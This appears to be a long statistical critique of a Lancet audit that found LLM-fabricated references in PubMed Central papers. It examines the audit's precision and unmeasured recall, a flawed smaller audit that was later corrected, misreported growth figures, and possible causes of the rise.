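In their own audit, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if Scholar had a clear match or showed several papers citing the same title. This rule avoids flagging obscure real works as fabricated, but it misses fabricated references that several papers have cited. The published accounts of the *Lancet* audit do not describe how the team treated entries that exist only as citations.

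LLMs don't seem to keep inventing the same papers, which would make the problem worse. In the later experiment, 50 of the references that Topaz and colleagues removed were known fabrications. The models rarely reproduced them, and only 0.1% of the identifiers overlapped. Repeats are more likely to come from authors copying references from one another, and Topaz said in Columbia Nursing's announcement that other papers already cite some of the fakes.

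The audit took place in February 2026, so a fabricated reference from early 2023 had about three years to be copied, while one from January 2026 had a few weeks. If the system accepted entries that exist only as citations, it would have missed more of the older fabrications, making the rise since 2023 look somewhat steeper than it was.

### Classifying what remained

According to Practical Neurology, the search result determines how a reference is classified. The music trial's title is in none of the four databases, so that reference counts as fabricated. The shortened title belongs to a real paper, so that reference is a reference error if it lists the migraine paper's PMID and a correct match if it lists the PMID of the paper with that title.

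In the later experiment, Topaz and colleagues normally accepted either a PMID or a DOI as evidence that a model had identified a real paper. When they accepted only PMIDs, the share of answers with a real title and a working identifier fell from 30.9% to 18.0%. The fabricated share did not change, because an answer with a real title isn't counted as fabricated even if its identifier is missing or wrong.

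Topaz told ThePrint that the core of the team's method "is not AI judgment" but "a binary check against four databases". Whether a paper exists is a yes-or-no question, but the software first selected which references to check, using a graded similarity score, a cut-off, a set of filters and an LLM's reading of titles. The search also required a judgement about how close a result must be to count as the same paper.

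Topaz's description is fairest as an answer to the worry that an AI accused authors of inventing references. In the order of steps that CIDRAP gives, the LLM could clear a reference, but it could not classify one as fabricated without the database search. Its errors, like those of a loose cut-off, would mostly have made the count of fabricated references too low. It is hard for outsiders to work out how much too low, because the published accounts don't give the cut-offs, filter rules or LLM instructions needed to repeat the procedure.

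## How accurate the classification was

Ella Flemyng of Cochrane told Retraction Watch that the researchers validated their approach on 500 records. Topaz told 林 that independent reviewers did the checking, and CIDRAP reports that the check found the classification had a precision of 91%.

The formula for precision is:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

TP (true positives) and FP (false positives) are the numbers of fabricated and real references, respectively, that the system classified as fabricated. In the audit, TP and FP add up to 4,046. At 91% precision, about 3,680 of those references are fabricated and about 360 point to real works.

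Lin's article uses a Chinese word for the 91% that usually means accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right. We would learn almost nothing from accuracy here, because a program that approved all 97.1 million references without checking them would be right more than 99.99% of the time. An unrelated 91% also appears in coverage of the audit, as the share of affected papers with only one or two fabricated references.

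False alarms matter more when we count papers instead of references. If each of the 360 false alarms was the only flagged reference in its paper, about 13% of the 2,810 affected papers would contain no fabricated reference.

### How the team drew and checked the sample

The published accounts do not explain how the team chose the 500 records. The team can't have drawn them at random from everything the system checked, because only one reference in 24,000 was fabricated, so a sample of 500 would almost certainly contain none. Most or all of the records must have come from references the system had flagged.

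If the system had classified all 500 as fabricated and the team picked them at random, the 95% confidence interval for the precision would run from 88% to 93%, which means between 275 and 480 of the 4,046 references were wrongly classified. If the system had instead classified half of the 500 as reference errors, only 250 records would count toward the precision, and the interval would widen to between 87% and 94%. Sampling error is a fairly small concern in both cases.

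The reviewers' own judgement is harder to assess. The Slop's *97 million citations scanned fake references surged 12 fold*, a second-hand account that quotes Topaz's remarks to *Nature*, reports that three reviewers checked 500 flagged references and confirmed only about seven in ten as fabricated. This conflicts with the 91%. The lower figure might be the share on which all three reviewers agreed, or might apply to references flagged at an earlier step. The 91% has better support because Topaz gave it himself.

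None of the accounts reports how often the reviewers agreed with one another, or whether they knew how the system had classified each reference. The agreement rate would be useful to know because some cases are hard to judge, such as a title that could be either a loose paraphrase or an invention. A reviewer who had been told that a reference was probably fake might also have stopped searching for it sooner.

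Reviewers cannot prove that a work doesn't exist by failing to find it. If they searched only the four databases the system used, they would have missed the same obscure works and confirmed some of its mistakes, so the true precision would be below 91%. Reviewers who also looked at publishers' websites and journals' tables of contents would have caught more of these errors.

### Why rare events are hard to count

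Even a checker that wrongly flagged only one real reference in 10,000 would raise about 9,700 false alarms across 97.1 million references. If it also caught all of the roughly 3,680 fabricated references that the audit found, only 27% of the references it flagged would be fabricated.

To reach 91%, the audit's whole sequence of checks can have mistaken only about one in 267,000 real references for a fabricated one.

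Precision depends on how common fabricated references are, so a figure measured on one collection doesn't apply to another. The same checker would have much higher precision on an essay written by a chatbot in which half the references were fake. If it wrongly flagged one real reference in 10,000, nearly every reference it flagged in that essay would be fake, and its precision would be close to 100%.

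Badalova and Mayr's test of five checking tools illustrates this. Of their 104 references, 33 had problems, 26 of those in a single document. They counted each tool's hits and mistakes, which is enough to calculate its precision and its recall, the share of all the problem references that it catches:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

FN, for false negatives, is the number that the tool misses. Two of the five tools compare as follows.

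| | RefChecker | HalluCiteChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Problem references caught (TP) | 32 | 18 |
| Problem references missed (FN) | 1 | 15 |
| Correct references wrongly flagged (FP) | 36 | 20 |
| Precision | 32/68 = 47% | 18/38 = 47% |
| Recall | 32/33 = 97% | 18/33 = 55% |

Judged by precision alone, the tools are equally good. But RefChecker caught nearly every problem, while HalluCiteChecker missed almost half.

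Neither tool could have done the *Lancet* audit's job. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged 28% of the correct references in the test. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 27 million of the audit's references, and fewer than one in 10,000 of its flags would be right. The comparison is a little unfair because the tool had to read its references from PDFs and would probably do better with the archive's tagged text. Still, reaching 47% precision when a third of the references have problems is much easier than reaching 91% when one in 24,000 does.

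### Why the validation could not measure recall

Practical Neurology lists as one of the audit's limitations that its validation estimated precision but not recall. The validation checked only flagged references, so it could identify false alarms but not fabricated references that the system had missed.

To estimate recall directly, the reviewers would have had to look for fabricated references among the millions that the system cleared. If the system missed as many as it found, about one cleared reference in 26,000 would be fabricated, and the reviewers would have to check about 260,000 by hand to expect to find ten.

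To estimate how many fabricated references the system missed, the team could have planted a few hundred among real ones and counted how many it caught, though the result would depend on how closely the planted ones resembled those in published papers. Reviewers could also have checked a sample of the references that the LLM or a late filter cleared, where misses are more likely. The published accounts do not mention either test.

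The audit may have missed some fabricated references. In *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, a second interview by 林 (2026), *The Lancet*'s deputy editor Sabine Kleinert said that existing tools cannot always reliably identify highly realistic AI-generated references. She was speaking of checking tools in general, not the audit's system, and presumably had practical experience in mind, since the journal's editorial system screens submissions for references it can't verify in existing databases.

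Any checker that compares titles also has to balance accepting fake citations against rejecting real ones. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a test of three similarity cut-offs on 115 citations written by LLMs. At 80%, 21% of the citations were fakes that the checker accepted as real. At 95%, it recognised only 82.4% of the valid citations, rejecting some because of a missing subtitle or a formatting difference. The researchers settled on 90%. The *Lancet* team had to make the same choice, and aiming for high precision may have lowered its recall.

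The audit's count of 4,046 fabricated references includes false alarms and leaves out any fabricated references the audit missed. The count is too low if there were more misses than false alarms, which happens when recall is lower than precision. Recall wasn't measured, but precision was 91%, so the count is too low if recall was below 91%.

The audit almost certainly undercounted fabricated references, at least if we include those without a PMID. Even the low estimate of 1,200 fabricated references without a PMID exceeds the 360 false alarms. Topaz's description of the result as a "lower bound", which The Slop quotes, is therefore reasonable. A stricter lower bound would exclude the false alarms, leaving about 3,680.

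### What the errors do to the trend

Errors in the count affect the trend only if they change over time. For any period,

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

If precision and recall were the same in 2023 and 2026, dividing one year's rate by the other's would cancel them out, and the reported growth would be correct.

Precision was probably lower in 2023 than in 2026. Many false alarms come from typing errors, badly tagged titles and gaps in the databases, which have little to do with LLMs and should occur at about the same rate every year. Spread evenly over the audit's 2.47 million papers, 360 false alarms come to about 1.5 per 10,000. That would be a large part of the low rate in 2023 but very little of the high rate in 2026.

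| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | 2023 | Early 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 4.0 | 56.9 | 14-fold |
| False alarms, if evenly spread | 1.5 | 1.5 | none |
| Remaining | 2.5 | 55.4 | 22-fold |

On this assumption, the true growth was larger than the audit reported. Zhao and colleagues handled the same problem without trying to classify individual references. They treated the share of unmatched references from before LLMs as background and subtracted it from later years. The *Lancet* team's data start in 2023, when LLMs were already widely available, so the team had no earlier years to use as background.

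The 2023 rate also provides a rough check on the precision. If false alarms were evenly spread, there were at most four per 10,000 papers, because that was the whole reported rate in 2023. That would mean at most about 990 false alarms over the full period and a precision of at least 76%. A precision of seven in ten would require nearly five false alarms per 10,000 papers, which is another reason to doubt that The Slop's figure is the precision of the final classification.

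False alarms might also have become more common over time, because recent papers cite recent works, and the databases may not have listed all of those when the team ran its audit in February 2026. The true growth would then be smaller than reported, but it would not disappear. Even if all 360 false alarms fell in papers published from October 2025 onwards, the rate for those months would drop only to about 41 per 10,000 papers, still ten times the rate in 2023. This estimate assumes that papers were spread evenly over the audit's period.

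The published accounts give only the overall precision, but the validation records might show whether false alarms were spread evenly. If the team drew the 500 at random from the 4,046, about 40 of them should date from 2023. With an even spread, the reviewers would have rejected about 15 of those 40, compared with perhaps one in 40 from early 2026.

A change in recall could bias the trend in either direction. If the system caught half of the fabricated references in 2023 but only a quarter in 2026, the true growth would be twice the reported growth; if those rates were reversed, it would be half. Newer LLMs may invent titles that are closer to real ones, which would lower recall. Recall would rise if more fabricated references now carry a PMID. Because the team did not measure recall in any year, nobody can tell which effect was stronger.

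### An audit that overstated fabrication a hundredfold

A much smaller audit shows how wrong an automated count can be. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter of Bakırçay University in Turkey posted an audit of 50 papers that survey research on LLMs. İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations led to no identifiable work and took this as evidence that invented details were widespread.

A reader then asked how the 17.0% fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the failures. İlter rechecked the data and found that faulty software had produced most of the result. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), appeared in November. It identifies 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that İlter could check, or 0.14%, which is less than a hundredth of the original figure.

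Most of the trouble came from reading references out of PDF files. A PDF records where characters sit on a page, and software that extracts the text often loses the spaces between words. In one case the extracted text ran a DOI straight into the web address after it:

```
10.1145/3544548.3581340.URLhttps://doi.org/...
```

İlter's program read the whole string as the DOI, so the lookup failed and the program labelled the identifier a hallucination. Of the 154 citations it had classified as broken links, 116 had extra text attached to the DOI in this way and 33 were missing part of the DOI. Elsewhere, the missing spaces kept real titles from matching their records, and the program also seems to have processed pieces of tables and captions as references.

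It had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Those 16 papers contained a third of the references in the collection and nine of the 13 fabricated ones.

İlter traced all 939 citations that the first version had flagged as phantoms and found that none were fabricated. The program could now verify 652 of them as real works, and 208 matched no reference in the papers' source files. Measured against the corrected results, the first audit had zero precision and zero recall, because all 939 flags were false alarms and it missed all 13 references it should have found.

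For the second version, İlter read the references from the papers' source files and treated a failed lookup as "not checked" instead of "not found". The new program verified 93% of the references automatically and left 326 for manual review. The great majority of these were real works or items such as blog posts and technical reports. Nineteen were real works missing from every database the program searched, so reviewers who only repeated those searches could have mistaken them for fabrications.

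Even the improved program was poor at identifying fabricated references. It marked 49 references as not found or as carrying another work's identifier, but only five of them were fabricated, a precision of 10%. Its recall was 38%. Fabricated references were about 35 times as common in this collection as in the *Lancet* audit.

The *Lancet* team avoided the worst of İlter's original faults by working from tagged XML, and its PMID filter removed most reports and web pages like those on İlter's review list. These differences make a precision of 91% believable, but İlter's was only 10%, and the gap is large enough that it would help to see the reviewers' individual verdicts.

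İlter's corrected rate also has weaknesses. Nobody independently checked the verdicts, which İlter prepared with help from the LLM Claude. Two papers contain 11 of the 13 fabricated references, but the confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25% treats every reference as independent, so it is probably too narrow to describe survey papers in general.

### References that mix real and invented details

İlter calls nine of the 13 fabricated references chimeric because they combine details of real publications into one that does not exist. For example, ContrastiveMix is a real method for searching across languages, published by Do, Lee and Hwang, but one of the surveys cites it as a paper by Lin, Chen and Liu about understanding spoken language. The method's name and the conference are both real, so a reader who recognises them has little reason to check further.

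Comparing titles often can't distinguish a fabricated reference from a real work cited under a slightly different title. When İlter's program compared each reference with its closest match, eight of the 13 fabricated references scored between 50% and 85%, as did many real works cited this way. A cut-off strict enough to reject those fabricated references would also reject the real works, while a looser one would accept both.

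Checking the identifier can make a faulty reference look sound. One survey cites Self-Refine, a real paper by Madaan and colleagues, with the correct identifier from the preprint server arXiv, but the list of authors is invented and the title has "with GPT-4" added to it. A reader who follows the identifier finds a real paper with nearly the same title.

A biomedical reference like this would have a good chance of passing the *Lancet* audit, because its PMID would be real and its title nearly right.

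İlter also compared the authors, but this picked out only two of the nine chimeric references. Five others had titles so altered that the search no longer led to the real paper, and the remaining two passed as variant titles by the same authors. İlter found them by reading the entries.

İlter's and Topaz's definitions of fabrication also treat chimeric references differently. İlter looked for a publication that matched both the title and the authors, so a reference with a real title and invented authors would count as fabricated in İlter's audit but not in Topaz's.

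### What the team disclosed

Flemyng called the audit's findings "serious" and acknowledged that the letter discusses its main limitations, but she complained that it gives too little detail about the method. Her complaint seems justified, because details that don't fit in a letter can go in an appendix or an online archive.

Retraction Watch does not print a reply from Topaz on this point. His closest comment elsewhere, to ThePrint, mentions a yes-or-no check against four databases but doesn't supply the missing details.

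As far as the published accounts show, neither the code nor the data are public. The University of Eastern Finland's announcement links to an interactive website that presents the findings, but does not mention a release of the software, the list of 4,046 references or the 500 validation records. The website does not name the publishers with the highest rates. Topaz told Retraction Watch that comparing publishers would be misleading without adjusting for the number and type of papers each has in PubMed. At least one affected paper can be identified because the letter cites it, as a commenter on the Retraction Watch article noticed.

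Other researchers in this field have released more. Badalova and Mayr put their 104 hand-checked references in Zenodo, a public archive for research data. İlter posted the corrected audit's code, saved database responses and verdict on each reference there too. The materials from the first version are also public, so anyone can trace where the 17% figure came from.

The *Lancet* team could answer much of the criticism without releasing any software. The audited papers are open to everyone, so a list of the 4,046 references, each with its PMID and citing paper, would let outsiders draw their own sample and measure the precision again. But to measure recall, they would need to run the system itself on references they already knew were fabricated.

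## How fabricated references and affected papers were counted

The team reported its results as two rates. One counts papers and the other counts references, but both divide by the number of papers published in the period:

affected-paper rate = affected papers / all papers

fabricated-reference rate = 10,000 × fabricated references / all papers

A paper with five fabricated references adds one to the count of affected papers and five to the count of fabricated references. The audit found fabricated references in 2,810 of 2,471,758 papers, which is one in 880, or 11.4 per 10,000. It found 4,046 fabricated references in total, or 16.4 per 10,000 papers.

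Some news reports got these counts wrong. Retraction Watch swapped two digits and gave the number of fabricated references as 4,406. CBS News reported that more than 4,000 papers cited nonexistent research, but that is roughly the number of references, as the same article correctly says later.

Most accounts give the rate of affected papers as "one in N" and the rate of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which makes the two hard to compare. The table puts the figures from HealthDay on one scale, with growth measured from 2023.

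| Period | Affected papers | Affected papers per 10,000 | Growth | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | – | about 4 | – |
| 2025, whole year | 1 in 458 | 21.8 | 6.2-fold | not given | – |
| October to December 2025 | not given | – | – | 51.3 | 12.8-fold |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 | 10.2-fold | 56.9 | 14.2-fold |

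Dividing the fabricated-reference rate by the affected-paper rate gives the average number of fabricated references per affected paper, which was about 1.1 in 2023 and 1.6 in early 2026. So most of the 14-fold growth in fabricated references came from a tenfold growth in the share of papers that had any. The rest came from a rise of about 40% in the average number per affected paper. Part of that rise may not be real, because false alarms probably occur one to a paper and made up more of the count in 2023, which would have pulled that year's average down.

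In 2023 the two rates were close enough that confusing them mattered little, but by early 2026 they were far apart. CIDRAP reports a "fabrication rate" of 56.9 per 10,000 papers without saying what it counts. A reader who took this as the number of affected papers would conclude that one paper in 176 was affected, but the audit found one in 277. The Decoder avoids the ambiguity by writing "fabricated references per 10,000 papers".

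### Where "twelvefold" comes from

According to the audit, fabrication grew "more than 12-fold". Among the published figures, only the rates for 2023 and the last quarter of 2025 give a ratio between 12 and 13. In that quarter there were 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, 12.8 times the 2023 rate. CIDRAP's description of a 12-fold rise "from 2023 through 2025" fits this comparison.

Other accounts apply the 12-fold figure to the wrong period. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that reposted a report from the medical news site MedPage Today, describes the rate as growing "more than 12-fold" from 4.0 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, and The Decoder makes the same comparison. That increase is about 14-fold, so "more than 12-fold" is technically correct but understates it.

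Applying the 12-fold figure to papers is a worse mistake. 林, in the article on *The Lancet*'s deputy editor, writes that the share of papers found to contain fabricated references had grown more than 12-fold. The Slop reports that such papers were 12 times as common in 2025 as in 2023, but the true figure is about six. None of the affected-paper rates given in the accounts reaches 12 times the 2023 level.

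Retraction Watch's report could confuse readers in the same way, though it does not quite make the mistake itself. It opens with a 12-fold increase in fabricated citations over two years but does not give the figures behind that increase. It gives only the rates of affected papers, which grew tenfold.

The tenfold figure measures how much more likely a new paper is to contain a fabricated reference, while the 14-fold figure is a better measure of how fast fabricated references are entering the literature.

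### The monthly series

The team grouped papers by publication date, not by when they were written or submitted. A paper can have more than one publication date. The *Lancet* letter came out on 7 May 2026, according to Columbia Nursing, but belongs to the 9 May issue, according to HealthDay. Some journals post articles online months before assigning them to an issue. The published accounts do not specify which date the team used. The choice could make the rise start a little earlier or later, but it would hardly change its size.

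Columbia Nursing's announcement reproduces the team's chart, which plots the fabricated-reference rate for each calendar month. The rate stayed at about 4 per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 and began to climb sharply in mid-2024. (The Slop dates the start of the sharp increase to 2023, when the line was still flat.)

Small movements in the 2023 part of the chart mean little. If the archive's papers were spread evenly over the audit's 1,145 days, each month had about 66,000 papers and, in 2023, only about 26 fabricated references. Chance could easily take that count down to 16 or up to 36, so monthly rates of 2.5 and 5.5 per 10,000 papers would both be consistent with a steady rate of 4. A single paper with 18 fabricated references would add 2.7 per 10,000 to its month's rate, which would have been a large increase in 2023 but is barely noticeable against the 51.3 of late 2025.

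None of the accounts gives either rate for 2024, the year the rise began. Badalova and Mayr, like the news reports, skip from 2023 to 2025.

The totals allow a rough estimate of the affected-paper rate for 2024. Under the same assumption that papers were spread evenly over time, the audit covered about 788,000 papers a year and 106,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. At the published rates, about 279 papers would have been affected in 2023, 1,720 in 2025 and 382 in early 2026. These add up to 2,381, which leaves about 429 of the 2,810 affected papers for 2024, a rate of 5.4 per 10,000, or roughly one in 1,800.

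The estimate depends on how many papers the archive holds for each year. If the number grew by 5% a year, the 2024 rate drops to about 4 per 10,000. If half the papers from early 2026 had not yet arrived by the time of the audit, that rate rises to about 7. Either way, the full-year rate for 2024 was much closer to 2023's than to 2025's.

The rise in affected papers seems to have only started in mid-2024, although Retraction Watch reports that the team placed the sharpest increase then. If the first half of 2024 was like 2023, the second half would have averaged about 7 affected papers per 10,000, twice the old level but only a third of the 2025 average. Most of the increase in affected papers came after the end of 2024.

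The same method gives a fabricated-reference rate for the whole of 2025. Subtracting the references that belong to 2023, 2024 and early 2026 from the 4,046 leaves about 2,500, or between 31 and 34 per 10,000 papers, and the other assumptions about the number of papers barely change this result. The 2025 rate is about eight times the 2023 rate. The twelvefold figure compares all of 2023 with only the last three months of 2025, when the rate was rising quickly. It is a reasonable description of the situation at the end of 2025, but it doesn't measure growth from one year to the next.

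### The last seven weeks

The final point on the chart covers 1 January to 18 February 2026, and the team drew it with an open symbol to mark an incomplete period. A short period does not by itself lower the rate, because it reduces both the number of fabricated references and the number of papers they are divided by. The figure is incomplete mainly because papers from those weeks were still reaching the archive.

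The 65% increase from one in 458 to one in 277 compares early 2026 with all of 2025, including its early months, when the rate was much lower. It therefore overstates how much the rate rose in a few weeks. A fairer comparison is with the quarter just before, when the fabricated-reference rate was 51.3. It rose 11% to 56.9 in early 2026.

Even that 11% could be due to chance. Under the even distribution assumed above, the two periods contain roughly 1,000 and 600 fabricated references. If these were independent events, the difference would be barely statistically significant. But fabricated references come in groups, several to a paper, so the totals are less stable than their size suggests. The published figures are not enough to show whether the rate was still climbing in early 2026 or had begun to level off.

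The accounts also give no confidence intervals for any of the rates. For the affected-paper rate, it's possible to work out approximate ones from the estimated counts:

| Period | Affected papers per 10,000 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.5 | 3.1 to 4.0 |
| 2025 | 21.8 | 20.8 to 22.9 |
| Early 2026 | 36.1 | 32.5 to 39.7 |

On these figures, the growth from 2023 to early 2026 was between about 9-fold and 12-fold, far too large for sampling error to explain. The intervals account only for chance, not for misclassified references or papers that arrived late.

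### How many fabricated references each paper had

Of the 2,810 affected papers, 2,564 (91%) had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more. CIDRAP's statement that 91% "of 2,564 papers affected" had one or two is slightly wrong, because 2,564 is the number of papers in that 91%, not the total.

The accounts do not give separate counts for papers with one and two fabricated references, but at least 1,820 papers, or 65% of all those affected, must have had exactly one. The 246 papers with three or more contained at least 738 fabricated references, which leaves at most 3,308 for the other 2,564 papers. Since each of those papers had at least one, no more than 744 can have had two.

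Papers with three or more fabricated references made up 9% of the affected papers and one in 10,000 of all the papers in the audit, although Journal Metrics, a blog about academic journals, describes them as "common in the dataset". They contain a larger share of the fabricated references, between 18% and 37% by the same arithmetic.

Most affected papers had only one fabricated reference, but the fabricated references were still heavily clustered. If 4,046 of them had been scattered at random over 2.5 million papers of equal length, only about three papers would have had two or more. Allowing for some papers' much longer reference lists would raise this to a handful. The audit found 246 papers with at least three. Whatever causes one fabricated reference in a paper evidently tends to cause others too, as we would expect if an author took several references from the same source without looking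 them up.

The most striking example is the urinary-diversion paper, which appeared in an open-access cancer journal and dealt with techniques for joining the ureters, the tubes that carry urine from the kidneys, to a piece of bowel. Surgeons do this when they have to route urine around the bladder or replace the bladder. Of the paper's 30 checked references, 18 (60%) were fabricated. At the audit's average rate, a paper with that many checked references would have about a 1 in 800 chance of containing even one fabricated reference.

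The accounts do not give the full length of the paper's reference list, so 60% is the share of the references the team could check, and the share of the whole list may differ. Retraction Watch had reported a worse case in March that is not among the audit's published examples. A librarian found that 12 of the 14 references in an article about bowel surgery, published by Springer Nature, did not exist.

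The affected-paper rate counts the urinary-diversion paper, with its 18 fabricated references, the same as a paper with one in a list of 80. A count of references reflects that difference, but neither rate measures how much a paper depends on the invented work. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University, who called the analysis "simplistic", told Retraction Watch that the audit did not distinguish references critical to a paper's scientific argument from those that matter less. One fabricated reference can do more damage than several if the paper's main conclusion rests on it.

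A low number of fabricated references in a paper doesn't prove that they were honest mistakes. The team found two authors who were the core co-authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. The papers contained 15 fabricated references, on subjects as varied as gene-editing diagnostics, vaccines designed with AI and gut bacteria. That is an average of 1.4 per paper, the same as the average for affected papers across the audit. Individually, many of these papers would look like the honest mistakes that Topaz thinks are common among papers with one or two fabricated references. The pattern shows up only when someone groups the papers by author.

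### Reviews compared with other papers

Review articles, which summarise earlier research on a question, had a rate of 16.7 per 10,000, 57% higher than the 10.6 for other types of paper. Several accounts repeat the 57% figure but call it a difference in the "fabrication rate", the same phrase they use for fabricated references per 10,000 papers. In 林's interview, as printed in Chinese, Topaz explicitly gives the figures as numbers of fabricated references.

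The overall averages show that this is almost certainly wrong. The average for all papers has to lie between the rate for reviews (16.7) and the rate for other papers (10.6), and its position depends on what share of the papers are reviews. There were 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers overall. To produce that average, about 95% of the audited papers would have to be reviews, which is absurd for an archive made up largely of original research. There were 11.4 affected papers per 10,000 overall, which would require a believable 13% or so to be reviews.

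So if the figures cover the same papers and dates as the totals, they must be the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference. About one review in 600 contained a fabricated reference, compared with one in 940 other papers. The error may have come from the translation or the ambiguous phrase "fabrication rate".

By the same reasoning, the audit included about 310,000 reviews, of which roughly 520 were affected. Those 520 would be only about 18% of all affected papers, so a publisher that screened only reviews would miss most of the affected papers.

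Topaz gave 林 two reasons why reviews might be worse affected. Their reference lists are longer, so an invented entry is easier to overlook. Writing a review also means sorting and summarising many papers, the task researchers most often give to AI tools and one that readily produces invented references.

The length of the reference list might explain the whole difference between reviews and other papers. If every reference has the same small chance of being fabricated, a paper with twice as many references is about twice as likely to contain a fabricated one. The average paper in the audit had about 39 checked references. If reviews averaged 58 and other papers 37, the rate of affected papers would be 57% higher among reviews, even if their authors were no more careless than anyone else.

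Many reviews have well over 58 references. If reviews averaged 80 references that the system could check, other papers would average about 33, and a reference in a review would be roughly a third less likely to be fabricated than one elsewhere. To find the actual difference, the team would need to divide the number of fabricated references in each type of paper by the number checked. The published accounts don't include this comparison or the average length of a review's reference list.

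For a doctor who relies on a review, the rate per paper is still the relevant one, because a longer reference list is more likely to contain a fabricated reference. But the 57% figure is poor evidence that people who write reviews use AI more or check its output less.

### Why the team did not name publishers

According to Retraction Watch, the team's interactive website shows that one unnamed publisher's fabrication rate is more than 14 times that of the most selective journals. (This figure is unrelated to the 14-fold growth in fabricated references since 2023.) Topaz declined to give rates for individual publishers, saying that a raw comparison ignores differences in the number and type of papers they publish.

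A small publisher with 500 papers in the audit and one affected paper would have a rate of 20 per 10,000, nearly twice the average. A publisher that specialises in reviews would tend to look worse than one that mostly publishes short reports of experiments, even if both checked references equally well.

The year of publication could distort the comparison more than either of these. Two publishers could both have exactly the average affected-paper rate in 2023 and in 2025 and still have different overall rates. If the first published 80% of its papers in 2023 and 20% in 2025, while the second was growing fast and did the reverse, their overall rates would be 7.2 and 18.2 per 10,000.

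These objections apply equally to the fourteenfold figure that the team did publish. It compares the worst publisher with a group of journals chosen for being selective, which is close to comparing the two ends of the range. The accounts do not mention any adjustment for size, type of paper or year, or specify whether the rate counts papers or references and which journals are in the selective group. A large gap between publishers is quite plausible, but fourteenfold is not a reliable estimate of it.

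Journal Metrics reports from the same website that more than a third of the fabricated references, which would be at least 1,350, came from a small number of large open-access publishers. Large publishers also produce a large share of papers, so this doesn't show that their rate of fabricated references was above average. Their rate would be about average if they published a third of the audited papers, and more than three times the average if they published a tenth. The blog does not give their share of the papers.

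## What the timing says about the cause

Topaz told 林 that the timing of the rise was revealing. According to the letter, as quoted by CIDRAP, LLMs "became broadly available in late 2022 and 2023", and papers take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication. Papers written with an LLM's help would therefore appear in PubMed Central "from mid-2024 onward", which is when the monthly rate began rising sharply. The letter also gives reason to suspect LLMs by citing earlier studies in which 30% to 69% of the references they generated on biomedical subjects were fabricated.

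### A gap of at least a year

ChatGPT, which brought LLMs to a wide public, came out on 30 November 2022. By the letter's own figures for the time from submission to publication, a paper submitted that day would have appeared between 10 March and 18 June 2023, a year or more before the curve turned. A paper published on 1 July 2024 would have been submitted between mid-December 2023 and late March 2024. Publication delay therefore accounts for the timing only if the cause took effect at the very end of 2023. If it took effect when ChatGPT came out, another 12 to 16 months need explaining.

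Some of that time is easy to account for. The 100 to 200 days are counted from submission, so they leave out the months authors spend writing. Researchers also needed time to hear about the tools, try them and trust them with references. But authors often add references while revising, so references made up by a chatbot could have entered papers submitted before ChatGPT existed.

Studies that test LLMs give a rough idea of the full delay, because they can't start until the model is released. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) dated 1,845 publications that compared LLMs, most of them journal articles, and found a median of 474 days between a model's release and online publication. Counting 474 days from ChatGPT's launch gives 18 March 2024, only a few months before the turn. But 190 of those publications were already out by the end of 2023, and using a chatbot to write a paper takes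 less preparation than running a study of one. If many authors had been taking references from chatbots from the start, the audit's chart should show some increase in late 2023, but it shows none.

Preprints allow a better test because they don't wait for peer review. If journdal delays explained the date of the turn, preprints should have turned three to six months earlier. Zhao and colleagues tracked nonexistent references in three preprint collections and PubMed Central, and dated the steepest rise in all four to mid-2024. They describe the collections together, so that date could hide a gap of a few months. If there was no gap, publication delay explains very little of the timing.

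Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tools changed. Researchers used LLMs to help with writing as early as 2023, but the tools later gained web search, and researchers began using them as research assistants that generate citations. An author who once compiled references by hand and used a chatbot to fix the grammar might now use it to find the literature too.

Tools that can search could still lead to more fake references, because the number of fakes depends on both a tool's error rate and how many references people take from it. If the error rate halved while authors took ten times as many references, the number of fakes would rise fivefold. Zhao and colleagues offer this explanation only as a possibility and present no data on which tools authors used. For journal papers, it also requires the new tools to have been in wide use by about the winter of 2023–24.

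### Paper mills and changes in indexing

According to CIDRAP, the letter says that increased paper mill activity and changes in journal indexing might also have contributed. Topaz went further, telling 林 that both had raised the rate, along with changes in peer review. He also said that the study had not established a cause, and that the causes compound one another because a fake reference from any source gets through when journals don't check.

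Paper mills could account for the entire early 2026 rate. If they produced 1.5% of the audited papers, the low end of the estimates for science as a whole, about one mill paper in four would need to contain a detectable fabricated reference. If they produced 5%, the high end, about one in 14 would. The tenfold rise in the rate is harder to attribute to mills. They were operating well before 2024, so either their output grew enormously or they began to use LLMs, in which case mills and LLMs would both be part of the explanation.

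A paper mill that supplies many customers would tend to leave clusters of affected papers in certain journals and groups of authors, and the same invented reference might appear in several papers. Fabricated references would be spread thinly among unconnected people if they came from ordinary researchers using chatbots carelessly.

Zhao and colleagues found that the increase was mainly among papers with a small share of unmatched references. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, compared with 0.018 points for papers with at least half unmatched. The researchers take this as evidence against a "few bad apples" explanation. The pattern rules out a large increase in papers with mostly fake references, but it doesn't rule out paper mills, which can also produce papers with one or two fakes each.

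A change in indexing could raise the average rate even if no existing journal had changed, for example if the archive had started to include journals with weak checks. Following a fixed set of journals through the whole period would test this. The published accounts include no such comparison and no explanation of which indexing changes the team had in mind.

Still, the indexing of new journals could explain the whole rise only if fabricated references were far more common in those journals than in established ones. Suppose established journals stayed at the 2023 rate of 3.5 affected papers per 10,000, and newly indexed journals published a fifth of all papers in early 2026. About one in 60 papers in the newly indexed journals would then need to contain a fabricated reference.

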